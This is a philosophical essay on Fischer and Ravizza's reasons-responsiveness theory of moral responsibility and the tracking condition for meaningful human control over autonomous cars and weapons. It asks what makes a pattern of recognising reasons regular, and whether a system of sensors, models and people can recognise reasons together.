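# Regular receptivity to reasons in systems made of sensors, models and people

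## What are guidance control and the tracking condition?

Guidance control is the kind of control over an action that, according to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person needs in order to be morally responsible for it. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argue that the process leading to the action must be able to recognise and respond to reasons, meaning facts that count for or against the action. The tracking condition applies the same idea to arrangements in which people act through sensors and software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), mainly with autonomous weapons in mind, and researchers have since extended the discussion to cars, surgical robots and medical diagnosis.

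*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a supervised automated car that keeps its lane, detects objects and other road users, and responds to them using software trained on data from public roads. Under normal circumstances, it can complete a trip without help. The driver does not have to hold the wheel but must stay alert and be ready to take over when the car signals with a visual message and a loud sound. The car does not monitor whether the driver is alert.

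Suppose a cyclist swerves out from behind a parked van. The car's sensors detect a shape, its model labels the shape, and the driver may or may not look up. Together, these determine whether the car brakes. Each component picks up some facts and misses others. Do the car and driver together recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense? Someone with a list of everything the pair would and would not brake for might understand why it brakes in some cases and not others, or might find no sense in the list. Fischer and Ravizza worked out what it means for a single human being to recognise reasons in such a pattern.

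### Guidance control

*Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) also begins with a car, but one without automation. Fischer wants to turn right, signals, turns the wheel, and the car goes right. He could have gone left instead. In a second version, the steering has a fault he doesn't know about. If he tried to go anywhere else, the car would still go right, along the same path. He doesn't try, so the fault has no effect. He guides the car to the right in the same way in both versions, and this is guidance control. He also has regulative control, Fischer's term for the power to guide the car somewhere else, but only in the first version. Fischer argues that responsibility requires only guidance control.

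One can object that the driver with the faulty steering could at least have tried to go left. Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments answer this objection by adding someone who would intervene in the agent's brain at the first inclination to choose otherwise. The agent acts for his own reasons, and the intervention is never needed. Fischer holds that such an agent can be responsible because of how the action actually came about, and that any alternatives left in the story are too slight to be the basis of his responsibility.

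Fischer and Ravizza use the word "mechanism" for how an action comes about. Fischer explains that he means roughly "way" and does not want to posit any special thing. Ordinary deliberation is one mechanism, and direct electronic stimulation of the brain is another.

Even if only the actual course of events matters, we can test it by asking what would have happened in other scenarios, because a capacity is a feature of the actual process that a single run does not display. A glass on a shelf is fragile now, and we explain its fragility by describing what would happen if it fell. In the same way, we hold the mechanism fixed, vary the reasons, and look at how the agent would respond. The other scenarios need not be open to the agent, since we use them only to describe the process that did operate. Frankfurt's intervener does not undermine this test, because a different mechanism operates in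 the scenario where he steps in, so that scenario does not count.

Guidance control requires a mechanism that is the agent's own as well as responsive to reasons, since a hypnotist or a hidden electrode might produce a responsive one. On Fischer's account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which means having certain beliefs about themselves. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise them, the agent sees that her decisions have effects in the world, sees that others may react morally to her because of those effects, and bases both beliefs on her evidence. Their example is a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the procedure is random and cannot afterwards blame the coin. A physical object is already part of how this decision is made, which makes the later step to machines seem less abrupt. Many philosophers dislike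 the subjective side of ownership, and Fischer has said that he could give it up without losing his main claims.

### How much responsiveness?

Responding to a reason takes both receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to choose and act on the reasons one has recognised. A person's reactivity can be impaired while their receptivity is intact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He accepts that he ought to help, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult for him to go out.

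Fischer and Ravizza consider a very demanding and a very lenient account of how far an agent must recognise and act on reasons to be responsible, then settle on one in between. To compare these accounts, let S be the set of scenarios in which the same mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, meaning a reason strong enough to justify acting differently. Let R be the scenarios within S in which the agent recognises that reason, and A the scenarios within R in which he also acts on it.

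Strong reasons-responsiveness requires A = S, meaning that whenever there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises it and does otherwise. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper that tests Fischer and Ravizza's theory against research on autism, illustrates the problem with this requirement using a weak-willed shoplifter. His desire to steal is not overwhelming, and he knows that stealing is wrong, but he steals anyway. His theft is a scenario in S that lies outside A, so his mechanism is not strongly responsive. The strong requirement must therefore be too strict, because it would excuse him and everyone else who knowingly does wrong.

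Weak reasons-responsiveness requires only that A contain at least one possible scenario in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason and acts on it. The same paper describes a second shoplifter who would hold back only if a moody teenager were reading the novel *Ham on Rye* in the café next door, which he would take as a reason not to steal. In every other situation he could not resist. He passes the weak test, but few people would think this odd sensitivity gives him control over his thefts. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

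In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book published online in 2012, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) defend their own position, moderate reasons-responsiveness. They argue that responsibility sets a stricter requirement on recognising reasons than on reacting to them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, summarise the position as requiring a mechanism that is regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral, and at least weakly reactive to reasons, which need not be moral. In the notation above, A must still have at least one member, and the members of R must form a pattern that a third party could understand and that is at least minimally grounded in reality.

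The position gives the right verdict on both shoplifters. The weak-willed one is responsible because he recognises reasons against stealing in an ordinary way that others can understand, and he could act on them. The other is not responsible because, although he reacts in one scenario, nobody could make sense of what he does and does not count as a reason.

Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern of recognising reasons but only a single instance of reacting to one, because they use the other scenarios as evidence that the agent could have recognised, and could have acted on, the reason that was actually there. They think one instance of reacting is enough because reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. We can infer very little from one instance of recognising a reason. The second shoplifter would take note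 of a teenager's choice of novel, but we can't infer from this whether he could take note of the shopkeeper's loss. If an agent would recognise an intelligible spread of reasons, it is plausible that he could have recognised the actual one too.

The claim about reactivity is the more doubtful of the two. An agoraphobic might leave the house if it were on fire and still be unable to leave it for a stranger. Commentators have objected to the claim, and Fischer has replied that he could adjust his account to do without it. He would then have to say how much reactivity responsibility requires. The account would still require a pattern in receptivity, because that requirement does not depend on the claim about reactivity.

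### People and machines as one mechanism

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed this theory in response to a political debate. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. There was wide agreement that humans should stay in control, but no detailed account of what that meant. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is part of the process but controls very little of it. The driver who looks up at a loud signal with a second to spare has little more control.

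Fischer and Ravizza's theory suited the purpose because it bases responsibility on the process behind an action, and one can examine whether that process responds to reasons. If responsibility instead depended on a power that only human beings have, handing part of a decision to a machine might end responsibility at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the general debate about free will, and treat guidance control as a promising starting point whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility.

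Fischer and Ravizza mostly discuss mechanisms inside one person's head, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had to extend the theory. They cite the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, whose work on the extended mind holds that human thinking can include things outside the brain. If an autonomous system is part of the decision mechanism through which people act, the conditions for guidance control apply to the people and the machine together.

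The argument depends heavily on that "if", and the article cites the extended mind without arguing for it. The step may need less support than it seems to, though. If a mechanism is just the way an action came about, then the way the supervised car came to brake plainly includes its sensors and its model, wherever minds end. Deciding when two scenarios involve the same mechanism looks harder. The test of responsiveness holds the mechanism fixed across scenarios, and Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases to decide when it is the same one. Deliberation and a neurosurgeon's electrode are clearly different mechanisms, but it is much less clear whether a trip in which the software brakes and a trip in which the driver takes over after a warning involve one mechanism or two. The answer determines whether the driver's ability to recognise reasons counts towards the system's receptivity.

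### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven enlarge the mechanism to cover the whole system, including its operators and interfaces, and restate responsiveness as tracking, a term they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system's behaviour should vary with the moral reasons that human agents have for acting or not acting.

Nozick wanted to explain why a true, well-supported belief can fall short of knowledge. In an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt, a viewer leaves a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal to make coffee. While he is away, rain stops play and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final between the same two men. He comes back, sees Federer serve for the match, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. Federer does win the real match. The viewer had good grounds for his true belief, but it does not follow the facts,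 because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

Nozick therefore requires that the belief would have changed had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a soldier who uses some method or system M to find out whether there are children at a target:

- If there were no children at the target, and the soldier used M to find out, M would not yield the belief that there are.
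- If there were children at the target, and the soldier used M to find out, M would yield the belief that there are.

Both conditionals are needed, because a detector that always reports "no children" satisfies only the first, and one that always raises the alarm satisfies only the second. The "would" matters as well, because a detector might have been right on every mission so far only because every target happened to be easy, and that record does not show what it would do at a difficult one. Fischer and Ravizza use the same style of test. They hold the method fixed, change the circumstances and look at the response. Fischer had already compared his account of responsibility with Nozick's account of knowledge in *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* (1987).

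Knowledge of the facts is not enough for control, because a weapon could detect children without fail and fire anyway. The 2018 article therefore requires a double tracking relation: the system must make its users' beliefs follow the relevant facts, and it must also follow those users' moral reasons and put them into effect. In the article's example, the target turns out to contain no children, only young men carrying explosives, whom the soldiers might consider a legitimate target, so the system's behaviour should change. The example changes the facts and the reasons together, perhaps unavoidably, since what people have reason to do depends so heavily on the facts. A system can still fail to track one without failing to track the other. The weapon that detects children and fires anyway fails to track reasons. If a weapon has instructions to spare children but no sensor that can identify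 them, it fails to track facts.

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. It applies, in the article's words, "no matter how many system levels, models, software, or devices" stand between a person and the final effect. The reasons may be those of designers or legislators, not only the operator's. A system that fails the condition resembles a person acting under a phobia or a powerful drug. A human mind still causes what happens, but without the rational control that responsibility requires.

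The condition applies to the whole arrangement, so a system with a faulty part can still meet it. A footnote to the article describes a fuel gauge that always shows ten per cent more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew who know about the bias, but not for a new crew who haven't been told.

### What the tracking condition leaves out

A system that strictly met Nozick's conditionals would give the right answer in every relevant scenario, so it would have no misses to form a strange pattern. No real detector does this, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require it. Because they want to admit machine-learning systems, which work with probabilities, they allow that in practice one may have to set a "reasonable threshold" for how reliable a system must be to count as tracking. Their design guideline is that a system should track the relevant reasons on "a sufficient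 number of occasions". Even when they summarise Fischer and Ravizza, they write of recognising strong reasons in a "sufficiently broad range of circumstances" and do not mention regular receptivity, an understandable pattern or a third party who judges it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later state the tracking condition as co-variation with human reasons, as mercury in a thermometer co-varies with temperature, and they do not require a pattern either.

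In the earlier notation, the 2018 tracking condition sets a minimum size for R relative to S, while Fischer and Ravizza's condition restricts the pattern R may have. They added this restriction when they stopped requiring perfection, because once some failures are allowed, it matters which ones. The tracking condition also allows some failures, but it restricts only the size of R.

The article compares tracking to the lawlike way in which mercury follows temperature. Lawlike behaviour is regular, but this does not bring the pattern back in, because a system can regularly follow the wrong thing. The article itself gives the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a simple rule that anyone could have stated. The tracking condition correctly rejects this classifier because it gets cases wrong, since it would call a husky in the snow a wolf,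 regardless of whether its answers are coherent. The words "demonstrably and verifiably" do not help much, because a tester can verify a success rate without making sense of the failures.

A better candidate is the article's second condition, tracing. It requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold them responsible for those effects. A system can meet this condition without regular receptivity, because tracing concerns what somebody knows about the system rather than how the system recognizes reasons. One could argue that nobody really understands the capabilities of a system whose pattern of recognition makes no sense. But an engineer with a complete table of test results would know what the system can do, and could foresee its effects well enough to answer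 for them, without knowing why it fails in some cases and not others.

Two hypothetical supervised cars face the same thousand scenarios in which there is sufficient reason to brake, and each car, together with its driver, recognises that reason in 990 of them. The first car's ten failures all happen in dense fog, at distances where neither camera nor driver can make out a person. The second car's happen in clear daylight. At the same crossing and speed, car and driver recognise one pedestrian as a sufficient reason to brake but not three pedestrians. A threshold of 99 per cent admits both cars, although an observer can make sense of only the first car's failures.

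## What makes a pattern of recognition regular?

A car that brakes for one pedestrian but not for three fails in a way that seems senseless even without a theory, but it is harder to say exactly what is wrong. Fischer and Ravizza faced the same difficulty with human agents and proposed regular receptivity to address it.

### Strange patterns

The shoplifter who would hold back only if a teenager next door were reading *Ham on Rye* recognises a reason in just one scenario. Requiring more scenarios would not solve the problem, as McKenna explains in a note to a 2005 paper on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, crediting the two of them with the observation. In his example, Edwina's willingness to help Edward depends on whether he is wearing a Yankees cap. If it also depended on whether he had just been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic, she would respond to three facts instead of one, but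 McKenna finds this pattern no less perverse.

If Edward is hurt, knowing that Edwina would respond to garlic doesn't help us judge whether she could take note of his injury, and neither would knowing three hundred such facts.

Another repair is to exclude these facts because they are not reasons. A teenager's choice of novel is not a reason against stealing, so perhaps the shoplifter has not recognised any reason at all. This would also exclude Edwina. But a strange pattern can consist entirely of good reasons, as Todd and Tognazzini show with an example about a concert ticket.

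### The definition

You buy a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. You would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Both prices are excellent reasons not to buy the ticket, and it is a mystery how anyone could see this about the lower price but not the higher one. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that, unless you have an explanation that makes this pattern understandable, you are not morally responsible for buying the ticket, even at $50.

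They state Fischer and Ravizza's definition in two clauses. On this definition, a kind of mechanism is regularly receptive exactly when both of these hold:

1. In some possible scenarios where that kind of mechanism is at work, the agent has sufficient reason to act differently and recognises it.
2. Those scenarios together form an understandable pattern of recognition.

The $5 million scenario satisfies the first clause by itself. The second clause is meant to exclude the ticket buyer but, read literally, it doesn't. It concerns the scenarios in which the agent recognises a reason, and a list of those could include $5 million and omit $6 million without looking odd. Todd and Tognazzini's explanation solves this by applying the clause to the situations in which the agent would recognise sufficient reason and those in which the agent would not. In the earlier notation, R (the scenarios in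 which the agent recognises the reason) has to lie within S (the scenarios in which there is one) in a way that makes sense, so a tester needs to record failures as well as successes to discover a strange pattern.

### Order, interview and reality

Fischer and Ravizza explain what makes a pattern understandable outside the definition, in a few pages of their 1998 book. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* quotes the central passages, which contain three requirements. They concern the order of reasons, an imagined interview, and the pattern's connection to reality.

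Order requires the agent to see how reasons fit together and why one is stronger than another, and to understand that if one reason is sufficient, a stronger one must be too. A reason is stronger if it counts for more against its competitors. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, Sarah has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. She is only a little tired, so her promise outweighs her reason to rest. If she thought slight tiredness justified breaking her promise, she would have to think exhaustion justified it too.

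Fischer and Ravizza imagine a third party who interviews the agent about actual and hypothetical scenarios. The answers must form a pattern that the interviewer can understand, given the agent's preferences, values and beliefs. Suppose a woman turns down free concert tickets for Friday evening and pays a high price for Saturday night. Her choices seem puzzling until the interviewer learns that she keeps the Sabbath. The interviewer doesn't have to keep it too, because Fischer and Ravizza require only a "minimally comprehensible pattern".

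An interviewer who accepted whatever the agent believed could make sense of almost any pattern, so the pattern must also be "minimally grounded in reality". On McKenna's reading, the interviewer is an idealised third party, sane and reasonable, whose approval shows that the pattern is not bizarre and that the agent is in touch with reality. It still helps to treat intelligibility and grounding in reality as separate requirements, because we can follow someone's thinking without believing that it has anything to do with the world.

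Each demand can fail while the other two hold. A donor might recognise one child's hunger as a sufficient reason to give up a holiday, but not the hunger of that child and seven others. He explains that he can picture one child, whereas eight feel like a statistic. An interviewer can follow this, since many people have felt something similar, and the hunger is real in both cases. But the order is wrong, because the group of eight includes the one child.

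Suppose a violinist would recognise a gas leak at home, a friend's wedding or a lost dog as a sufficient reason to miss a rehearsal, but not a sprained wrist, a neighbour locked out in the snow or a rail strike that would strand her overnight. All six are real reasons, and none is a stronger version of another, so she isn't accepting a weaker version of a reason while rejecting a stronger one. But she cares about her wrist and her neighbour, and nothing she tells the interviewer explains why she recognises some of these reasons and not others.

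A man who believes that coins transmit his thoughts to an enemy takes one coin on a shop counter as a reason not to go in and two coins as a stronger reason. An interviewer who knew of the belief could predict all his answers because his reasons are consistently ordered, even though none of them is a fact.

The donor is the most debatable of these cases. One objection is that the interviewer can explain him but understands him only in that sense. If understanding a pattern means seeing it as reasonable, the donor also fails the interview, and the demand about order is just one part of what the interviewer checks. The book gives this objection some support, because Fischer and Ravizza ask for an "appropriate pattern of reasons-recognition" and explain the phrase in terms of how reasons fit together. Mere explanation would also be too easy a standard, because a psychologist who knew enough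 about the shoplifter's past might explain even his response to *Ham on Rye*. So the interviewer must find at least some rational sense in the answers. How much is hard to say, since Fischer and Ravizza clearly want to leave room for agents whose values are odd or unattractive.

### Counting reversals

The demand about order is the easiest of the three to state exactly. Fischer and Ravizza state it in words, but it has a natural formal version.

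Describe each scenario by the strength of every reason against the action, so that scenario X is a list of strengths (x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ), with zero for any reason that is absent. Write X ≤ Y if each strength in Y is at least as great as the matching strength in X. In other words, Y contains every reason in X at least as strongly. Let r(X) = 1 if the agent recognises sufficient reason in X not to act, and r(X) = 0 if not. The demand is then:

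- If X ≤ Y and r(X) = 1, then r(Y) = 1.

A reversal is a pair of scenarios that breaks this rule. The $5 million and $6 million tickets are such a pair.

The rule makes sense only if the rest of the situation stays the same, so that the reasons in favour of the action are no stronger in Y than in X. If the $6 million ticket were part of a charity auction, a very rich buyer might sensibly refuse to pay $5 million for an ordinary seat but pay $6 million for this one. Todd and Tognazzini may have this kind of story in mind when they allow the buyer to explain herself.

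The relevant facts must also be no harder to detect in Y than in X. A pedestrian in dense fog gives a driver as strong a reason to brake as a pedestrian in sunshine, but a driver who recognises only the second has not misunderstood how reasons relate to one another. Without this restriction, the car that failed only in fog would have many reversals. The difficulty must be one that a third party would acknowledge, such as fog or darkness, because if the facts only had to be hard for this agent to detect, every failure would be excused.

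Facts can also change one another's force. Heat may be a reason not to go running, and so may rain, but rain on a hot day can be welcome. Someone who stays in when it is only hot or only raining, but goes running when it is both, has not committed a reversal, because at least one of the reasons is weaker when both facts hold. Applying the rule therefore requires a judgement about how strong the reasons are in each scenario, not just a list of the facts.

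The table lists seven scenarios in which there is sufficient reason not to buy a concert ticket, and shows whether each of three imaginary buyers would recognise that reason. The buyers all know the facts in every scenario and care about their money, safety, friends and neighbours.

| Scenario | Reasons against buying | Nadia | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ticket costs $5 million | Yes | Yes | No |
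| 2 | The ticket costs $6 million | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | It costs $50, and the buyer has promised the evening to a friend | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | It costs $6 million, and the buyer has promised the evening to a friend | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | It costs $50, and a neighbour needs a lift to hospital that evening | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | It costs $50, and the hall's fire exits are locked | Yes | Yes | No |
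| 7 | It costs $50, and the ticket is a fake | Yes | No | No |
| Reasons recognised | | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Reversals | | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The rule applies to only four pairs: 1 and 2, 1 and 4, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. In every other pair, each scenario contains some reason that is missing or weaker in the other. Nadia reverses three of the four. She recognises scenario 1 but neither 2 nor 4, and she recognises scenario 3 but not 4. All three reversals come from one fault: she recognises nothing when the price is $6 million. If we added more scenarios at that price, the count would rise even though Nadia had not changed. The number of reversals is therefore a poor measure of how irregular someone is, though a single clear reversal is good evidence that something is wrong.

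Having no reversals is not enough for regular receptivity. Omar has none because he never recognises any reasons, so the rule never applies. Ruth recognises as many reasons as Nadia and puts none of them in the wrong order. Yet she can see that $5 million is too much for a ticket, but not that $50 is too much for a fake. She would stay at home for a friend, but not for a neighbour who needs a hospital. Given what she cares about, an interviewer could not make sense of her answers. The man who fears coins would have no reversals either.

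A stricter rule might count Ruth's pattern as irregular. Fischer and Ravizza write that a stronger reason must also be sufficient, and they do not say that it must be of the same kind. If we could add up all the reasons in a scenario into a total weight, w(X), we could compare any two scenarios. The neighbour's need presumably weighs more than the evening promised to a friend, so Ruth would have a reversal under this rule. An agent with no reversals in this stricter sense would recognise everything above some total weight and nothing below it, which is about as understandable as a pattern can be.

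The stricter rule requires somebody to supply the weights. People disagree about whether a promise outweighs a neighbour's need, and examples like the hot, rainy day make it doubtful that reasons simply add up. We could use the agent's own values, as the interviewer does, but then we could not count reversals until we had learned those values from the interview. The weaker rule can find fewer faults, but anyone can check them without first deciding how much promises matter compared with money. With it, we can still fault a car that brakes for one pedestrian but not for three in clear daylight, provided that the three are as easy to see and braking is no more dangerous.

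### How much regularity?

No human being recognises reasons with perfect regularity, and Fischer and Ravizza do not expect it. They say, in a passage quoted by Todd and Tognazzini, that a mechanism must show "some suitable degree of regularity" and that how much to require is a matter of judgement. One reversal among all the possible scenarios need not excuse a person from responsibility. Without this allowance, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything, but it is risky because someone like Todd and Tognazzini's Tony, who cannot recognise one particular person's pain as a reason, may then count as regular enough.

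If regularity comes in degrees, responsibility might too. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, keep Fischer and Ravizza's requirement as the minimum and argue that people who meet it can still be more or less responsible. One agent can be more receptive than another by being sensitive to a wider range of reasons or by processing them in a more understandable way.

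Their example of range is Tara, a wine snob with real expertise. She chooses wine in light of its tannins and terroir, which most people know little about, so she is more receptive than they are to reasons within the domain of wine. Jared, who grew up in a home that paid little attention to manners, misses many reasons of etiquette although he is regularly receptive in general. Neither has a strange pattern of recognition; they differ from most people in how many reasons they recognise.

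Coates and Swenson illustrate intelligibility with Super Bowl tickets. Someone who thought $1,000 too expensive but not $1,001 would be plainly irrational. Larry, a less extreme case, has little money to spare. He recognises that tickets costing more than $1,000 are too expensive for him, but not that tickets costing more than $500 are. Coates and Swenson regard his receptivity as less intelligible than that of someone equally short of money who would recognise both.

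Larry has no reversals, since he recognises every price above a certain point. He is hard to understand because of where that point lies given his finances, and only an interviewer who knew about his finances would notice. The case also suggests that the two dimensions are less separate than they look. Prices between $500 and $1,000 are sufficient reasons that Larry misses, so one could equally describe him as sensitive to a narrower range. The distinction is clearer in a case like that of Nadia and Ruth, who recognise the same number of reasons but fail in quite different ways.

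Coates and Swenson apply both dimensions to crime. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store. Each would have refrained if they had known the store had security cameras, and they would have known if a camera had been slightly more visible, so they seem equally able to react to reasons. Most people would still hold Alexandra less responsible. Coates and Swenson argue that this is because young teenagers appreciate fewer moral reasons than adults do and apply them in a less principled way. They admit that teenagers also have trouble controlling their impulses, which is a matter of reactivity, so the case does not fully isolate receptivity. Someone who doubted that receptivity has degrees could attribute the whole difference to impulse control.

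Racists and bigots are a harder case for this view. Some of them seem unable to see that they have moral reasons to treat everyone equally, which would make them less receptive and so less responsible. Yet many people think they are exactly the ones who deserve resentment. Coates and Swenson reply that present receptivity only partly determines how responsible someone is. The bigot also shows that a pattern of recognition can be intelligible even when its range is too narrow. A man who always disregards the interests of an entire group is easy to understand and predict, but he is at fault for the reasons he leaves out.

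In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, a person either is responsible or isn't, and degrees belong to praise and blame. In *Replies* (2000), they discuss Fred, an agoraphobic invented by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Fred has not gone out for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, though he would leave the house if it were on fire. Fischer and Ravizza hold that he is responsible for staying in but are not inclined to blame him. They suggest that the fact that it would take something as drastic as a fire to move him could help to build a theory of blameworthiness, as could people's profiles of receptivity and reactivity more generally. The two pairs of philosophers would therefore study the same profiles, but they disagree about whether a weaker profile makes Alexandra less responsible than Davis, or equally responsible but less to blame.

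Neither pair explains how to weigh range against intelligibility. Suppose one agent recognises nearly every reason but has a few bizarre gaps, and another recognises far fewer reasons but in a perfectly intelligible pattern. On Coates and Swenson's view, each has an advantage on one dimension, but the view doesn't determine which is more receptive overall. Most real comparisons will require weighing the two dimensions, but the comparison between the two supervised cars doesn't, because each car recognises 990 reasons out of 1,000 and the one that fails only in fog has the more intelligible pattern.

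### Is the pattern in the answers or in the observer?

A pattern counts as understandable if a third party can understand it, so an agent might count as regularly receptive with one interviewer but not with another who is less clever or less patient. This is a worry because whether someone had control over an action should not depend on who asks about it afterwards.

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a way to treat patterns as facts. His main subject is whether beliefs are real, but he begins with pictures made of black and white dots. One can transmit any of these pictures by listing the colour of every dot. If the dots form regular bars, one can send a much shorter message describing the bars. If random errors have spoiled some dots, one can describe the bars and list the exceptions, which is still shorter as long as there aren't too many. Dennett holds that a pattern is real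 if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

An agent's answers in the interview are data of this kind. A list of yes-or-no answers to 1,000 scenarios takes 1,000 bits. For the car that fails in fog, a shorter description could be "recognises the reason except in dense fog beyond a certain distance". Anyone who knew the weather and distance in each scenario could reconstruct the list from it. So the car's pattern is real by Dennett's standard, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

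Unfortunately, the same is true of the other car, even if its failures follow no rule. We can say "recognises the reason except in these ten scenarios" and identify the ten. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten scenarios out of 1,000, so specifying one set takes about 78 bits, and specifying the number of failures takes about ten more. The total is less than a tenth of the length of the full list. We can compress the answers of any agent in this way if it recognises the reason in nearly every scenario. To learn anything about regularity from Dennett's test, we would have to apply it to the failures alone and ask whether we can describe them more briefly than by listing them.

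Even a short, accurate rule is not enough to make a pattern regular. Perhaps the second car fails whenever exactly three pedestrians are crossing. Like "Nadia recognises nothing when the price is $6 million", this rule would let us predict new cases very well. Such rules would be enough if a pattern only had to let us infer whether the agent could have recognised the actual reason, since the car could recognise four pedestrians and Nadia could recognise a price of $7 million. But they cast doubt on whether the agent is recognising reasons at all. If the car does not treat three people on the road as a reason to brake, then when it brakes for one person, it may be responding to something that tends to accompany people, such as a certain outline. Similarly, Coates and Swenson conclude that a buyer who sees $1,000 as a reason not to buy a ticket, but not $1,001 or $5,000, seems not to grasp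 the significance of the $1,000.

An understandable pattern therefore needs a short description that mentions reasons and what the agent values. "She won't go to concerts on the Sabbath" is such a description. "She responds to caps, Beatles songs and garlic" is short enough, but it does not connect those facts to anything Edwina could intelligibly care about.

This answers the worry only in part. The existence of a short description in terms of reasons does not depend on who is looking for it. But Dennett accepts that two observers may find different real patterns in the same noisy data. One may prefer a simple description with many exceptions, and the other a more complicated description with few, and there may be no deeper fact that settles which is right. Two interviewers could differ in this way over an agent who is mostly thrifty. One would see thrift and carelessness, and the other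 a more complicated set of values with hardly any lapses. Fischer and Ravizza leave the required degree of regularity to judgement, so they have no formula for deciding between the two interpretations.

Their requirement is also stricter than Dennett's in one respect. A pattern that only an enormous computation could uncover would be real, but no sane and reasonable interviewer could follow it. Whether a pattern is understandable depends partly on the pattern and partly on what human minds are like, just as a star's visibility to the naked eye depends partly on the star and partly on what human eyes are like. A pattern can therefore be understandable even if a particular interviewer fails to follow it.

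## Can recognition belong to a system when no component has all of it?

A concert-goer does all the recognising herself when she reads a ticket's price, understands that it is a price, and treats it as a reason not to buy. When a supervised car approaches a cyclist, a camera, a model and a driver may each do one of these tasks. We need to know whether car and driver can recognise a reason together, when neither does all of the recognising, before we can ask whether they have a regular pattern of recognition.

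### Detecting, classifying and weighing

Recognising a reason involves detecting a fact, classifying it, and weighing it, which means treating it as counting for or against an action. A woman on the telephone smells something, takes it for burning food rather than the neighbour's barbecue, and treats it as a reason to hang up. Even one person can complete some of these steps without the others. A child may smell gas without knowing what it is, and a tenant who is about to move out may know it is gas and not care.

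In the supervised car, the camera might pick up a shape beside a parked van. The model then labels it a cyclist, and the driver hears a warning and treats the cyclist as a reason to brake. If the loudspeaker is broken, the camera and model still work, and the driver, who is looking the other way, would still brake for any cyclist she knew about. The car and driver have every capacity that recognition needs, but they do not recognise this reason, because the label never reaches her.

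So the steps have to connect. As a first attempt, we could say that a system recognises a fact as a reason against an action when:

1. the fact puts some component into a state that it would not otherwise be in;
2. that state, or something derived from it, reaches the part of the system that settles what to do, early enough to matter; and
3. it counts against the action there, so that it would prevail if the reasons on the other side were weak enough.

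The system recognises the reason as sufficient only if the weighing comes out against the action. It might still fail to act on that recognition. If a car's software commands the brakes to close but they are too worn to grip, the failure is in the car's reactivity, not its receptivity. The same is true of a company whose board votes to stop dumping waste but whose plant managers ignore the vote.

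None of the three conditions requires one component to do everything. But they only describe how information must flow, and a sceptic may doubt that this ever amounts to recognising a reason. Philosophers have debated this mostly in relation to companies.

### Companies that discover things

Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, answers the charge that corporations are puppets of outside forces. She argues that some corporations, universities, governments and armies act from their own reasons-responsive mechanisms and are responsible for what they do when they act this way.

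Her account allows for what she calls distributed decisions, which she says earlier theories of group agency did not. Large companies depend on specialists, who rarely have time to meet with everyone else whose contribution a decision needs. Each department settles its own part, and the company can end up with a policy that nobody chose. List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, quotes her description of employees who create and then follow such commitments just by doing their jobs, without being in a position to see them.

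Hess applies this to an imaginary company, ACME, whose new practices damage the environment. In one version, some employees notice the damage and change what they and others do, guided partly by ACME's existing commitments. In another, records of the damage pile up where anyone could consult them, and various costs accumulate. Employees respond piecemeal, and over time ACME returns to good environmental habits, perhaps without anyone intending or noticing it. But Hess holds that if employees notice the damage and take no external action, they have discovered it and ACME has not.

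"External" is better taken to mean external to the employee, not external to the company. On the second reading, a company would seem to recognise a reason only by acting on it, which would erase the distinction between receptivity and reactivity. Like the agoraphobic who stays indoors, a company should be able to see that it ought to clean up a river and still leave it dirty. If the employee reports the damage and the board weighs it but carries on, ACME has recognised the reason. If she keeps it to herself, the fact goes no further, like the label in the car with the broken loudspeaker.

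The piecemeal version is harder to accept as a case of recognising the damage. Perhaps one employee responded to a fine, another to complaints and a third to the price of waste disposal. If ACME would have kept polluting without these pressures, it recognised the pressures and not the damage. To find out, we would have to ask what ACME would have done without them, as we would with a person.

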